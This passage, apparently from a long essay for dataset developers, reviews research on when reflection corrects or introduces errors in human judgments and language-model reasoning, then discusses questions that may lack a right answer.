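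The best evidence on this point comes from *Do we de-bias ourselves?* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019), in which 62 people answered 50 variants of the problem in an hour without feedback. One variant described a building with 340 dogs and cats and 300 more dogs than cats. Participants gave their quick answers under a five-second deadline and a memory load. Of the 62, 38 got both their quick and final answers wrong throughout. Another 10 started with wrong answers but found the solution before the twentieth problem. The other 14 gave a correct final answer to the first problem and mostly stayed correct.

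Of the 24 people who learned or already knew how to solve the puzzle, only 5 gave right quick answers from the start. Most of the others corrected themselves once or twice and gave right quick answers from then on. For most of these people, a moment of reflection had produced the solution they later used without effort. This would be easy to miss in a count of answers, where the long run of 11s with an occasional 01 would suggest that reflection had contributed very little. Meyer's objection therefore seems right about the first encounter with this puzzle, while Bago and De Neys are right that in a series of similar questions, a typical correct answer needs no correcting.

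Researchers still dispute how often people solve the bat-and-ball problem without reflecting. Nick Byrd writes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that in his team's think-aloud research, roughly 20% to 80% of correct answers came without reflection, depending on the test, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. He also thinks the transcripts could help show whether those people had solved the equation or used a shortcut.

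For a developer, the order of the questions could matter as much as the time allowed. A judge who labels several hundred similar items may correct herself on the first few and answer the rest correctly at a glance. Her later quick labels would be as good as considered ones, but they would poorly represent a newcomer's quick answers.

### Teaching people the answer

Boissin and colleagues tested whether an explanation could produce the same change. They told people that the answer is 5 cents, that many people think it is 10, and that a 10-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20. The explanation did not include algebra or an instruction to halve the first answer. In a preliminary test with 104 people, accuracy rose from 21% on the original problem to 68% on a version with a banana and an apple.

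The main experiments used the two-response design, with eight seconds for the quick answer. In the first study, after two explanations, the accuracy of final answers rose by 34 percentage points and that of quick answers by 30. In the second, after three explanations, the gains were 47 and 46 points. Control groups solved the same problems without explanations, and the accuracy of their final answers rose by 9 points in the first study and 6 in the second. In the second study, the share of problems on which the trained group's quick and final answers were both right rose from 6% to 52% after the explanations, while the share of corrected errors rose only from 7% to 10%. When this group was retested, the improvement in quick answers had lasted at least two months.

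Accuracy stayed around 95% on the control problems, in which the first number that comes to mind is right. People who had learned only to halve that number would have failed these problems. The training did not help everyone, however, and in the second study 36% of the trained group's answers were still wrong both times, after three explanations of nearly identical puzzles.

A dataset can therefore contain few corrected errors for two opposite reasons. Before training, people rarely corrected their mistakes because they rarely noticed them, while after training many had made no mistake to correct. One can infer little about the quality of the quick labels from a low rate of corrected errors without also knowing how many final answers are right.

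### When people keep the wrong answer

Meyer and Frederick spent years trying to get people to reject 10 cents. Their 2023 paper covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, according to the abstract in *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024). The figures in the next two paragraphs come from *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a summary with long quotations.

Meyer and Frederick first tested whether warnings helped people solve the bat-and-ball problem. In one comparison, 13% of people solved it without help and 23% solved it after reading "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". The effects of other warnings ranged from a 9-point drop in the success rate to a 17-point gain. The researchers then supplied the first step of the correction by telling people that the answer is not 10 cents. In eight experiments with 7,766 people, this hint raised the success rate by 16 to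 23 points, but many participants still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people who switch to 5 cents after the hint "careless", and those who cannot or will not find the right answer even then "hopeless".

One stronger prompt named the correct number and asked people to consider whether it could be the answer, and 31% then got it right. Another, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), stated the answer and asked people to enter it in the blank. Of about 1,000 respondents, 23% entered something else. They can't all have been unable to subtract, and some probably weren't reading. The "hopeless" group in the other experiments presumably includes people like them. But inattention probably doesn't explain all the failures, since many people gave arguments for the wrong answer when the researchers asked.

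CUHK Business School describes an experiment in which researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, then asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group solved the bat-and-ball puzzle themselves, and most answered $100 and $10. When asked the same question, three-quarters argued that the prices did differ by $100.

Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their first answer, but only roughly, and accept it if it is nearly right. In the original problem, $1.00 and $0.10 add up to the right total and differ by almost the right amount. When the researchers made the price difference smaller, people slowed down and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%. If the bat cost only 10 cents more than the ball, for example, subtraction would give $1.00 for the ball and leave 10 cents for the bat, and people would quickly see that the bat should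 not be cheaper. On this account, reflection is good at removing absurd answers but much less likely to remove plausible ones that are slightly off.

A person may also know that an answer is doubtful and decide that fixing it isn't worth the trouble. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, borrow a model of effort in which, put simply, the value of attempting a correction is

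$$P(\text{success given the effort}) \times \text{benefit of success} - \text{cost of the effort}$$

A person who doubts her arithmetic, cares little about the answer or is tired may sensibly leave a mistake alone. To test this, researchers gave 1,210 people in Britain ten puzzles with no time limit, then unexpectedly asked them to try the same ten again. Some participants learned which common answer was wrong, some could earn 10 pence for each right answer, some had both and some had neither. They excluded people who admitted to getting outside help the second time.

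| Second attempt | Share of first-round errors corrected |
|---|---|
| No hint, no payment | 13% |
| Payment | 16% |
| Hint | 23% |
| Hint and payment | 27% |

The hint added about 10 points and the payment 3 or 4. People in this experiment were already unhurried when they first answered, so even a considered judgment can contain errors that the same person would fix on another try. Sirota and colleagues estimated random switching from the rate at which people in the same group switched from right to wrong. They compared the 13% with this rate and found that corrections were clearly more common. The comparison is cautious because some right-to-wrong switches may have come from reasoning instead of chance.

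In two later experiments, lack of ability was hardly an obstacle to correcting an error. Participants chose between two answers, and some read a full explanation of why one was right and the other wrong. Some also had to do an extra sorting task to change their answer. The extra task made people less likely to correct their errors. A reward offered in one experiment made them more likely to. A developer creates a similar disincentive by paying judges a flat fee per label and letting them submit sooner if they keep their first answer.

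People are most likely to correct a mistake when the question gives them a standard to check their answer against, they notice a conflict, they know how to find a better answer, and they think the effort is worthwhile. The Moscow question in the 2018 project met the first condition well, but many of the project's political claims did not, because even a volunteer with a search engine might find nothing in six minutes that settled the matter.

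### News headlines and expert questions

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) extended the two-response design from puzzles to political news headlines. They showed true and false headlines to 1,635 Mechanical Turk workers, who first judged each one under time pressure and a memory load, then reconsidered it without these constraints. The workers' belief in false headlines fell between their quick and final answers, but their belief in true headlines did not. Reflection therefore made them better at telling the two apart.

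Another group gave only one, unhurried answer to each headline. Its members believed false headlines less than the other participants did in their quick answers, so the improvement did not depend on being asked twice. The gap between supporters of different parties was about the same in quick and final answers, so the study found no sign that people use deliberation to defend whatever suits their party. Some psychologists had expected such reasoning to make judgments worse. These are average effects, so they do not show how many individual judgments got worse.

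Experts make correctable mistakes too. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other experts, who had or were pursuing doctorates in the same fields, answered 65% of them correctly. They then saw the right answer with the writer's explanation and could say whether they had made a mistake. Leaving out the clear mistakes they recognised raises their accuracy to 74%. Skilled people from other fields, who had free use of the web and averaged more than 30 minutes per question, got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

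The nine-point difference suggests that a fair share of expert errors are slips that the experts know enough to recognise. It doesn't measure how many they would have found by themselves, because they saw the answer first and may have agreed too readily with a confident explanation. The non-experts had motivation, time and a search engine but still could not match the experts' scores, which shows that knowledge matters.

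### Do puzzle results carry over?

The headline study found that reflection helped on ordinary material, but the shares in the two-response table all come from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. On most questions that a developer wants labelled, the quick answer is probably right, so there are fewer wrong answers for reflection to correct and more right ones it could change to wrong.

The size of this problem depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of quick answers that are right, k the share of wrong quick answers that people correct, and b the share of right quick answers that they abandon. Reflection changes accuracy by

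$$(1-a)\,k - a\,b$$

In the counts that Bago and De Neys report for tricky base-rate problems, 33% of quick answers were right (a). Reflection corrected 15% of the wrong answers (k) and changed 10% of the right ones to wrong (b), which raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. If k and b stayed the same on easier questions where 80% of quick answers were right, reflection would correct 3 errors and introduce nearly 8 in every 100 answers. At these rates, reflection would lower accuracy whenever more than about 61% of quick answers were right.

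But k and b vary, as the control problems in the same experiments show. On base-rate controls, where stereotype and numbers agreed, 92% of quick answers were right. People corrected 55% of their errors and abandoned 2% of their right answers, which raised accuracy by 2.5 points. On syllogism controls, 77% of quick answers were right, and people corrected 21% of their errors and abandoned 6% of their right answers. Accuracy there rose by only half a point, with 72 corrections and 64 new errors in almost 1,500 answers.

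The objection is right that puzzle results exaggerate how much there is to correct, and reflection brought almost no benefit on the syllogism controls. But ordinary mistakes don't seem harder to fix, since people corrected a far larger share of their errors on the controls than on the tricky problems. This is probably because many of the control errors were misreadings or wrong clicks with no tempting argument behind them.

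## When reflection introduces a mistake

Many students believe they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice exam, because changing it often turns a right answer into a wrong one. Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller tested this belief in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (2005). They searched 1,561 midterm papers from a psychology course for erasure marks and found 3,291 changed answers. About 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

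The students therefore corrected roughly 1,700 errors and introduced about 800, a gain of a little over half a mark per paper. This two-to-one ratio is close to what two-response experiments find on puzzles, where 0 to 4% of all answer pairs change from right to wrong. The students also chose which answers to revisit, and presumably changed only those they had come to doubt. Judges who have to reconsider every item might do worse.

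Kruger and colleagues think regret sustains the belief that students should stick with their first answer. Changing a right answer to a wrong one is more annoying than leaving a wrong answer alone, because the student already had the mark, so she remembers it better. When the researchers later asked students about a test they had taken, the students overestimated how often they had lost marks by switching answers and underestimated how often they had lost marks by sticking with them.

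Even in these exams, a quarter of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In some other tasks, reflection seems to do more harm than good.

### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber while others did an unrelated writing task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a photo lineup. The success rate was 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

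Later studies found smaller effects, and many used few participants. Dozens of laboratories therefore ran a much larger test, registering their plans in advance and following one protocol (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014, *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*). Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery. For five minutes, they either described the robber in as much detail as they could or listed countries and their capitals. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword. The lineup had eight faces, including the robber's, and participants could answer "not present".

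In the first round, the protocol mistakenly put the crossword after the description, whereas the best-known of the original experiments had put it before. When one laboratory noticed, 22 of the 31 teams reran the experiment in the intended order.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications after describing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, lineup | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
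| Video, crossword, description, lineup | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

Every laboratory found that describing the robber just before the lineup reduced correct identifications. Correctness is objective here, because one of the eight faces was the robber's. Comparing groups shows only the net effect of describing, but a net loss of 16 points means that at least 16 in every 100 people failed to make an identification they would have made if they had spent the five minutes on capital cities instead.

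Swapping the tasks changed both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the lineup, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which mattered. If the harm comes from choosing immediately after describing, it may rarely affect police lineups, because witnesses seldom see a lineup straight after giving a description, but it would often affect labellers who write a rationale and then pick a label.

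Some of the loss may come from caution rather than damaged memory. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were less likely to accuse somebody innocent and more likely to answer "not present". That answer was always wrong because every lineup in the large replication included the robber, but the same caution would have been right in a lineup without him. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* (Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart, 2013), a smaller study, found the effect in both children and adults, and identification accuracy did not depend on whether the lineup contained the person. This is some evidence against caution as the whole explanation, but the large replication could not settle the question.

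*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* summarises two explanations proposed by Schooler. Faces are hard to put into words, so describing one may leave a second, inaccurate record in memory that competes with the visual one. Or describing may get people into the habit of examining features such as noses and eyebrows one at a time, when recognising a face depends on taking it in as a whole. On either account, the effect should be greatest for people who can perceive more than they can put into words. Earlier work summarised in the paper supports this, as overshadowing tends to appear when a person's perceptual expertise exceeds their verbal expertise, and not when the two are comparable.

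Most labellers have the photograph in front of them, so the evidence from memory may not apply to their work. *Let's talk about faces* comes closer to their situation. People described faces to each other to decide whether two images showed the same person. Afterwards, they did slightly worse on an ordinary matching test in which both images were on the screen, though they may simply have been tired.

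### Giving reasons for a preference

The qualities people can name in a jam may not be the ones that make it good. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed with the experts less than students who just tasted. The original paper reports a correlation with the experts' ratings of about 0.11 for the students who gave reasons. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which relays a popular account of the experiment, gives 0.55 for those who just tasted.

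The proposed explanation is that people asked for reasons look for plausible ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is. They then adjust their rating to match, even if chunkiness had little to do with how much they enjoyed the jam. Wilson and Schooler found a second kind of harm when 243 students chose among college courses. Some students analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Rating every attribute seems to keep the good courses from standing out, since almost any course has some merit.

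Both experiments measure success by agreement with experts, a weaker standard than an answer key. A commenter in the online discussion *Thinking Too Much* points out that the experts may have rated the jams without analysing their reasons either. The students who just tasted would then have agreed with the experts because both groups used the same method, whether or not that method identifies the better jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept part of this criticism. They write that a change of attitude after introspection doesn't show that introspection did harm, and that the new attitude could even be better informed.

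The researchers therefore tried a different standard, the person's own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and some first listed reasons for liking or disliking the posters on offer. Some weeks later, those who had listed reasons were less happy with their choice than the others. This standard doesn't rely on experts, but satisfaction with a poster depends on more than choosing well.

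Sports forecasts have a much clearer standard of accuracy, the result of the game. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999), Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked people who considered themselves knowledgeable about basketball to predict the last-sixteen round of the American college tournament. Those who analysed their reasons before predicting picked fewer winners and predicted the margins less accurately than those who did not.

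An invented example shows how good reasons can produce this result. Suppose the favourite wins 70% of the time. Somebody who picks the favourite in all eight games will get 5.6 right on average. A second person writes down reasons, remembers an injured guard here and a clever coach there, and picks the underdog in two of the games. If her reasons carry no information beyond what already made the other team the favourite, she can expect

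$$6 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.3 = 4.8$$

correct picks. Each reason may be true, and she still loses 0.4 of a correct pick for every game in which it leads her away from the favourite.

None of these experiments on reasons has been replicated on as large a scale as verbal overshadowing has, and related research suggests caution. In an experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis (2004), people spent four seconds reading each of 48 statements about four apartments. Before choosing the best apartment, some thought about the choice and others did a distracting task. The distracted people chose better, and Dijksterhuis concluded that unconscious thought handles complicated choices better than conscious thought does, an idea that became very popular.

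In *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a larger test of the claim that a moment of distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation. They tested 399 people under the conditions that earlier work had identified as most favourable to the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis showed that the positive results came from studies with small samples. They concluded that the claim had no reliable support.

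The jam study's explanation doesn't depend on unconscious thought, so it could be right even though the apartment result was not. But the study has the same weaknesses, which are a small sample, a surprising conclusion and a debatable measure of the best choice. The basketball study does have a proper standard for judging accuracy. It seems reasonable to conclude that listing reasons can introduce errors, that this probably happens most when the real reasons for a judgment are hard to put into words, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

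### Defending a conclusion already held

Reflection could also make judgments worse if people used it to argue for what they already wanted to believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream had helped.

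| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. Of those who used it, 223 out of 298 (75%) improved, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who didn't. Someone who looks only at the largest number in the table, 223, may conclude that the cream worked, but the right comparison is between proportions.

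Other participants saw the same numbers as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, people who were good with numbers solved the problem more often when the right answer suited their political side, and the gap between the parties was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively, doing the division when the tempting answer is unwelcome but otherwise accepting it.

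Even if this is true, a partisan who accepts a wrong answer because they like it has only failed to correct an error. Kahan's experiment recorded only one answer per person, so it could not detect anyone who started with a right answer they disliked and then talked themselves out of it.

There is also doubt about whether skilled reasoners are more partisan at all. The arithmetic has one right answer, so the standard is objective, but the result has not held up well. *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023), by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, found no such link. An earlier study of news headlines, *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), by Gordon Pennycook and Rand, had also found a different pattern. Among its 3,446 participants, those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false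 headlines from true ones, including headlines that suited their own party.

Some partisan differences may also arise because people scrutinize evidence unevenly based on what they already believe, rather than what they want to be true. Someone who has read a good deal of evidence that handgun bans reduce crime has good reason to look twice at a table that suggests the opposite, just as a chemist would recheck a surprising measurement. Researchers have to separate the effects of belief and desire in an experiment before they can attribute the differences to motivation.

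The two-response study of headlines described earlier comes closest to a direct test, and it found that the partisan gap did not widen after people reconsidered. Motivated reasoning may still introduce errors where people have a personal stake or must defend an answer in public. But it has the least support of the mechanisms discussed here as an explanation of why a considered label is worse than a quick one.

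### Watching the evidence in slow motion

People who want to judge a recording carefully often replay it in slow motion. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse ran four experiments in which 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in professional American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional than people who watched at normal speed. The researchers calculated that juries drawn from the slow-motion viewers of the murder would be roughly four times as likely to start deliberations unanimously in favour of a first-degree murder conviction as juries drawn from the normal-speed viewers.

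Slow motion made viewers feel that the person had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had really passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, seeing the footage at both speeds reduced the difference but did not remove it.

The researchers could not check whether the gunman intended to kill, so they could only compare the judgments made at the two speeds with each other. The different answers don't by themselves prove that the slow-motion judgments were wrong, since slow motion could reveal a deliberate movement that people miss at full speed. The evidence about felt time points to slow motion as the source of error. A viewer who feels that the gunman had longer to think than he actually had is mistaken about something that bears directly on intent.

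Jochim Spitz and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern among professionals in *The Impact of Video Speed on the Decision-Making of Sports Officials*. They showed 88 elite football referees recordings of possible fouls and compared their decisions with an expert panel's verdicts. The referees judged whether there had been a foul about equally accurately at normal speed and in slow motion, but they gave harsher cards after slow motion. So the effect has appeared in more than one setting, although the two studies measured different things.

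The slow motion causes this error, not the extra minutes of thought. A person could reflect for an hour on footage at normal speed without getting the false impression of time. If a developer gives judges both extra time and a slow-motion button, any new errors in the considered labels may come from the button.

### When to expect quick labels to be better

The experiments above suggest that reflection does damage when it displaces a good first impression. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes when an expert's first impression is likely to be good. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses, wrote it to find out where they disagreed. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen,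 and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned against relying on the expert's confidence instead, because people can feel sure of their intuitions even in fields where no one could have learned reliable cues.

Some intensive care nurses can tell that a premature baby is developing an infection before the test results come back. They see consistent cues and find out within days whether they were right. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events may have as much experience, but their cues are weak and their feedback is slow or ambiguous.

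A trustworthy quick judgment is not necessarily better than reflection, however. Chess meets both conditions as well as any activity does, and strong players are famous for seeing a good move at a glance. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (2012), Jerad Moxley and colleagues recorded the first move that players mentioned and the move they chose after several minutes, and had a computer assess both. Both experts and weaker players improved with the extra time.

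Chess and faces differ in how the extra time is used. A chess player who thinks longer tries out moves and replies, and so learns more about the position. A witness who describes a robber gains no new information about the robber's face and may lose some. This suggests adding a third condition to Kahneman and Klein's two. Considered labels should be worse than quick ones when the environment is regular, the judge has learned from good feedback in it, and the extra time replaces the learned cues with something less informative.

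Several predictions follow, though no one seems to have tested them as a set. Considered labels should be at risk of error when a form requires people to give written reasons for recognising a face or a voice, or requires a musician to explain why a note is or isn't in tune. An experienced nurse's considered label for whether a baby looks unwell should also be at risk if she must justify it from a checklist that leaves out what she noticed. If she uses the time to order a blood test, her considered label should be better than her quick one.

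Most of the labels that motivated the 2018 project probably involved little expert intuition for reflection to damage. Volunteers who judged political claims had no long record of practice with feedback, and the claims came from people who were trying to persuade, so neither Kahneman and Klein's first condition nor their second was met. Paid labellers are often in the same position, because many never learn which of their labels were right. When reflection introduces errors in their labels, a developer should expect mostly slips, confusions and overconfidence in a weak argument.

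### Reasoning models that leave a right answer

Developers can also have a language model reflect by writing out its reasoning before it answers, a method called chain of thought. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models that are now old on six tasks where psychologists had reported that thinking makes people do worse. Reasoning clearly hurt performance on three of the tasks. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to say whether a new string fitted it. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% after reasoning. Reasoning also lowered the scores of all six models tested on matching faces, and it made three models much slower to learn labels for a list of vehicles when a tempting rule had exceptions. Results were mixed on the other three tasks. One of these was the apartment choice,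 where reasoning mostly helped and where the original finding about people has failed to replicate.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's answer changes within a single attempt by cutting off its written reasoning after each step and forcing it to answer. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions described earlier, the open model Qwen3 ended up right 55.8% of the time. On another 22.1% of questions, it would have answered correctly at some earlier step but ended up wrong. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the figures were 58.3% and 33.3%. The 22.1% probably overstates the problem, because a model that wavers among four options through more than a hundred forced answers will often land on the right one by luck. Luck explains much less of the competition result, because those answers are numbers rather than options. Reasoning was still a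 large net benefit, since without it Qwen3 scored only 37.0% on GPQA and 25.0% on the competition. Stopping image-reading models early, as soon as two further steps left the answer unchanged, lowered their average accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%.

The kind of task matters for models as it does for people. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested several models on 100 short common-sense puzzles, with and without extended thinking. Thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on puzzles about everyday physics, a category with only five questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories in which characters hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. The accuracy of o3 fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest, with almost no change on two easier tests.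 However, the study limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, roughly the length at which another model, DeepSeek-R1, made most of its errors on these stories, so some of the reasoning may have been cut off before reaching an answer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that one current open model did better without thinking on some letter-manipulation tasks, while another did about equally well either way. A developer who wants a model to supply considered labels therefore has equally good reason to turn reasoning on and to compare the results with direct answers on a sample from each kind of task.

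### Would better reflection repair these mistakes?

A natural objection is that all of these people reflected badly. The basketball fans forgot how often favourites win, the jam tasters gave silly reasons, and the mock jurors did not allow for the playback speed. On this view, the experiments are evidence against careless reflection, and someone who reflected properly would keep the right answer.

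The objection that proper reflection doesn't introduce errors is trivially true if "proper reflection" means reflection that ends at the right answer. It is useful only if its proponents specify a way of thinking in advance, without using the correct answers, and predict that people who follow it will stop introducing errors. The evidence for that prediction differs between tasks.

The basketball mistake can probably be corrected. Anyone can start from how often favourites win and depart from it only for strong reasons, and in the invented example this would recover the lost picks. The slow-motion mistake is harder to correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, watching at both speeds, was only partly effective, and that viewers who knew the true elapsed time still felt that the gunman had longer.

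Liu and colleagues tried something similar with a model. In the vehicle task, each vehicle had a licence plate that identified it and a feature that matched the right label 80% of the time. GPT-4o reasoned about the feature, and its accuracy levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten. Prompts that firmly told it to match licence plates raised its accuracy to that of its direct answers. The model could reason better, but the researchers who wrote the prompts already knew which cue to use. The letter strings had no such cue, and prompts that steered the model towards more suitable reasoning recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

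Faces are the hardest case for the objection. Dehon and colleagues found that neither children nor adults who described a face more accurately were more likely to recognise it, as they should have been if poor descriptions caused the trouble. Judging by the large replication, describing the robber straight after the video and then doing something else for 20 minutes does reduce the harm, but this is hardly a better way of thinking about his face.

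A defender of reflection could reply that the wisest witness would know about verbal overshadowing and decline to write the description. That seems right, but she would be reflecting on which of her judgments to trust, not on who the robber was. She would also need to know beforehand that her first impression would be more reliable on this task. Most people who label datasets don't know this, and they follow their instructions. If the instructions require a written justification before every answer, even conscientious judges will introduce errors on the items where writing one makes their judgment worse.

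## When no fact settles the question

A witness who picks the wrong person from a lineup has made a mistake because someone else committed the crime. It is much less clear what could make someone wrong about whether a comment is rude, whether a government is democratic, or which of two careers is better. If nothing could, a person who changes her answer after reflection has neither corrected an error nor introduced one. Philosophers have described at least four ways a question might lack a right answer, though they dispute nearly all of them.

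### Four reasons a question may lack a right answer

The simplest reason is a vague boundary. Almost everyone would agree that a man of 20 is not middle-aged and that a man of 50 is. People may disagree about a man of 38, even if they know his exact age and speak the same language. On one common view, neither answer is right, because the way people use the phrase doesn't set an exact age at which middle age begins.

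People may also disagree about how to use a concept because they care about different parts of its meaning. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives democracy as an example. Some people think it means above all that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others emphasise every citizen's equal chance to become a leader, or constant participation in political life. A country where citizens take part in local decisions every week but cannot vote out the national government is undemocratic if majority choice matters most, but may be quite democratic if participation does.

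Gallie sets four conditions for a concept of this sort. People must use it to praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves, and the achievement must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept also know that others dispute their use, and they defend it. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship without scores or judges. One team excels at speed, another at direction and another at spin, and each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays best. He argues that no general principle could decide which supporters are right.

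A third possibility is that neither option is better than the other and the two are not equal either. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, recalls that she couldn't work out whether law or philosophy was the better career for her. She took the safer option, law, and later became a philosopher. She now thinks such choices can be hard even with full information about both options, so it is a mistake to assume that one must be better and the chooser just doesn't know which.

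The two careers were probably not exactly equal either. If they had been, a slightly higher salary would have made law the better choice, but in a hard choice a small raise usually doesn't settle the matter. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equal, one option can be "on a par" with another.

Other philosophers would say that such options can't be compared. Chang replies that Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and that we can imagine the sculptor improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If a tiny step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap always leaves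 a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. John Broome holds that supposed cases of incomparability are really cases in which "better than" is vague, but Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds his main premise doubtful. Parity may therefore be a form of vagueness.

Finally, the truth of an answer may depend on the taste or values of the person who gives it. Suppose Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, while Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question at length. Kölbel (2003) uses this example in *Faultless Disagreement* and defines a faultless disagreement as one in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither has made a mistake. He doesn't think every dispute about taste is faultless. A man who ranks one film star above another because he has forgotten what the other looks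 like has made a mistake that a photograph could correct.

Sometimes a question is contested because the researcher left out an answer. If the researcher asks whether the man of 38 is middle-aged and allows only yes or no, neither may be right, but "borderline" might be. Similarly, "neither is better" would be the right answer about two careers that are on a par. An extra option helps less when people disagree about whether a country is a democracy, because the two sides don't regard it as a borderline case. Each thinks the other has misjudged what matters most.

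### The argument from persistent disagreement

People often conclude that a question has no right answer because thoughtful people have disagreed about it for so long. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Some questions still divide informed and careful judges after long reflection.
2. Neither error, ignorance nor a different reading of the question explains the division.
3. Where none of these explains a division, no fact makes one side right.

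If all three are true, there are questions on which no fact makes one side right.

The first premise is true if "long reflection" means the reflection people have done so far. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether it is permissible to push one person into the path of a runaway trolley to save five. But nobody has considered every relevant argument, and people who disagree now might agree after another century. Geologists argued for about fifty years over Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move, until evidence from the sea floor settled the question in the 1960s. In 1930 there were many informed and careful geologists on each side, even though there was already a fact about which side was right.

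That observer would also have had trouble establishing the second premise. Ignorance explained the geologists' disagreement, but nobody could have been certain of this until the missing evidence turned up. Errors can also go unnoticed. In the bat-and-ball experiments, most people gave the same wrong answer before and after reflection, so a judge who reconsiders and keeps her answer may still be wrong. To establish the premise, someone would have to rule out every possible error, including those no one has thought to look for.

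Differences in how people read the question are a little easier to investigate. Cohnitz and Marques note in *Disagreements* that some disputes seem merely verbal and may not be real disagreements. Two people who argue about whether a country is democratic might be using the word "democratic" for different concepts. If so, they could end the argument by agreeing that the country has plenty of participation but no competitive elections.

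Gallie considers this objection to his bowling example. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and their supporters only think they disagree. He replies that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same admired model and each claims to carry on what was best in it. He adds that the rivalry may be worth keeping if it helps the teams develop that way of playing. This reply works fairly well for Christians who disagree about what a Christian life is, because they all appeal to one tradition. It is weaker for art, where Gallie admits there have been several independent traditions, so some disputes about whether an object is art may be merely verbal.

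The word "ignorance" in the third premise has two possible meanings. If it means lacking information that the judges could have obtained, the premise is false, because two people could have all the obtainable information and still disagree about a fact that lies beyond it. If it means not knowing some fact, whether or not anyone could find it out, the third premise is plausible. But the second premise then becomes the claim that no such unknown fact explains the disagreement, which is nearly what the argument was supposed to prove.

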